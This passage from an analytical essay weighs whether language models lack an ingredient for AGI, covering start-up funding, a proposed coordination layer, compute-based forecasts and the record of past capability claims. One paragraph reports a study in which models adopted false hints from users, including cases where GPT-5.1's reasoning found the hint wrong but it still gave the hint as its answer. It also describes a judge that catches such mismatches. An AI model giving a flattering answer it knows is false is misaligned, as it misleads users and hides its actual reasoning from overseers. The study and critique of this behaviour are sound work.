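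LeCun is not the only one looking elsewhere. Transformer reports these sums:

| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models and planning | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | World models | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Language models with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

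These investments total more than $3.3 billion. That counts against the idea that success with language models would leave alternatives without funds, although Shah and colleagues claimed only that most investment would stay where it is. The total is little evidence of whether the investors think the alternatives will work. A fund may back a company with a one-in-ten chance of success if success would be worth a hundred times the investment. This applies Christiano's reasoning about unlikely cases to profit.

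The products are at an early stage. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. They need far more data to improve, preferably first-person video of ordinary activities, and some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Silver has a more impressive precedent in DeepMind's AlphaZero, a project he led, which beat the leading chess program without studying human games. But chess always provides a clear signal of who has won, and much of ordinary life does not.

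It can also be hard to tell whether an alternative has supplied anything new. Unreasonable Labs reports that when an engineer asked its system for a sheet that was strong, flexible and light, the system proposed a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar answer, though they admit that neither of them is an expert. Scientists have published on such structures for decades, so the idea may well have already been available to a language model.

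### A missing coordination layer

Another answer is that language models are a sound foundation and the missing part belongs on top of them. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026), Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, accepts LeCun's view that language models do only fast, automatic thinking, which psychologists call System 1. But Chang thinks slow, deliberate thinking, or System 2, can come from a layer that controls how the model uses its stored patterns. The layer would direct the model to the right patterns, check that its reasoning supports its answer, keep track of earlier commitments, and decide when to revise an answer or refuse to give one.

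Chang's missing ingredient is the most favourable kind for a compositional model, because most of the components would exist and only their integration would fail, which a programmer could try to fix without retraining anything. In LeCun's view, an essential component doesn't exist.

Chang's theory gives each pattern a score,

$$S = \rho - d - \gamma \log k,$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly the prompt supports the pattern, $d$ how unstable the model's answer is when the wording changes, $k$ the number of examples in the prompt, and $\gamma$ the cost of adding more. The model follows whichever pattern scores highest. In one demonstration, Chang showed models two sums, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, in which the minus sign meant addition. Every leading model he tested then answered 11 instead of 5 to "8 − 3". Two examples had overridden a rule that the models must have met countless times in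 training. Chang describes the theory as a descriptive framework, so the formula can't yet say in advance how many examples a new task will need.

His main evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. He gave models mathematical problems with false hints. GPT-3.5 never adopted the hint, GPT-4o did so 4.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 11.4 per cent of the time. In some failures, GPT-5.1's reasoning reached the right answer and identified the hint as wrong, but the model still gave the hint as its answer. Chang then added a judge that wasn't given the right answer but compared each final answer with the model's reasoning, and made the model try again if the two didn't match. Sycophancy fell to zero, and the system still accepted 88 per cent of the hints that were correct.

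A check that works without the right answer is useful, and the result supports Chang's point that a model can have knowledge and fail to use it. But the study is small. If the true rate of sycophancy were 3 per cent, a test of 100 problems would still show no failures about one time in 20. The figures are also puzzling, because a model that tries each of 100 problems once cannot fail 11.4 of them. Being swayed by a false hint is also only one of many things that separate present systems from AGI.

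Chang says what would prove him wrong. He reports that leading models have safety scores of 20 to 75 per cent on questions about what would have happened if something had been different, compared with at least 96 per cent on questions about what they can observe. He predicts that no model will reduce this gap to within ten points through more training alone, without an external layer. It will be hard to verify that a commercial model has no such layer hidden behind its API.

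Other experiments count against the strict version of Chang's claim. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, reasoning models learned from training alone to stay accurate despite earlier errors. GPT-6 Astra kept orderly records of unfamiliar games with little help from its harness. Both are forms of the control that Chang assigns to a separate layer. The gains from harnesses suggest that coordination may well have been the bottleneck in many tasks, but a network can apparently learn some of it. Chang also concedes that his layer can't supply knowledge the model never learned or replace physical experience it needs, so a good part of LeCun's case still stands.

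### Forecasts tied to present abilities

Any list of missing abilities starts from what AI can do now. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ege Erdil (2025) argues that this starting point makes people underestimate what is coming. He grants that extrapolation often works well for tasks that AI already does with some competence. But he says it works badly for tasks that AI can't do at all, because past scores of zero don't show when performance will start to improve. He expects most future economic gains to come from those tasks.

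His main example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 per cent in ten years. As Erdil reconstructs it, language models could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and automating 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks, would be cost-effective. Cutting the cost of these tasks by about 15 per cent would raise overall productivity by roughly 0.8 per cent. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for better versions of the language models of the time, but it leaves out any new capabilities AI gains over the following ten years.

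For abilities that don't exist yet, Erdil would start from the human brain. The brain shows that some network can do the task with about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and about $10^{24}$ operations of learning by the age of 30. Companies can already match those figures, and for most tasks they have as much data as a person sees. Erdil thinks they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most about $10^{45}$ operations, and AI developers had so far used perhaps $10^{30}$. If the search is equally likely to succeed at any order of magnitude between the two, a thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 covers three of the 15 orders and gives a 20 per cent chance of success. Erdil halves this for uncertainty about his model, then says the chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly above 10 per cent, because developers can use extra computation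 to make up for a worse algorithm.

The calculation makes the missing-ingredient problem unusually clear, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumption that all 15 orders of magnitude are equally likely, which nothing about the brain supports. Someone who thinks researchers search far more cleverly than evolution would put most of the probability near the lower end and get a much higher figure.

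Erdil's criticism is more persuasive than his alternative, and it shows a limit on what a compositional model can do. A planner who treats the model's lower bound as everything AI will be able to do in ten years repeats the mistake Erdil finds in Acemoglu. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, and it didn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering. Christiano wrote his essay in the same year, and his assumption about methods has held up much better than Ng's list of abilities, though such a broad claim was also harder to get wrong.

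### How earlier claims have fared

The record of claims that AI lacks some ability gives Erdil a good deal of support.

| Claim | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computers need a programmer to specify every procedure (Frey and Osborne, 2013) | Wrong. Language models do many tasks for which nobody has written rules. |
| AI lacks reasoning (Hassabis, January 2025) | Much less true, though models still make basic mistakes. |
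| AI lacks hierarchical planning (Hassabis, January 2025) | Partly overtaken. AI has converted a program of 500,000 lines into another language in under two weeks. |
| AI can't invent hypotheses (Hassabis, January 2025) | Disputed. AI has produced new proofs, mostly for questions that people chose. |
| AI lacks long-term memory (Hassabis, January 2025) | Still largely true. Notes and retrieval help, but models don't keep learning from their work. |

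The program in the third row is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. *From AGI to ASI* lists its conversion among the achievements of 2026. Converting a program is a long job, but success is clearly defined because the new version has to behave like the old one. The conversion is therefore weaker evidence that AI can plan a project whose goal changes along the way.

Five claims are too few to establish a general rule, and Erdil chose examples that had failed. The surviving claims also concern abilities for which developers cannot easily collect examples or check answers automatically. Models improved quickly where developers could do either, as in mathematics and programming. Lasting memory and learning from little experience have improved less, and developers must wait a year to see the result of a year's learning on the job. Predictions that AI will never do something have a poor record,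 but the view that some abilities are much harder to add than others has held up well.

Future models might also find the missing part themselves. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that scaling doesn't have to solve continual learning directly, because a scaled-up model might invent a solution as a researcher would. He doubts this will happen soon because he thinks language models will have difficulty going beyond the current paradigm. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. If they are right, a compositional model could describe the system that makes the discovery well but describe the system that developers build with it poorly.
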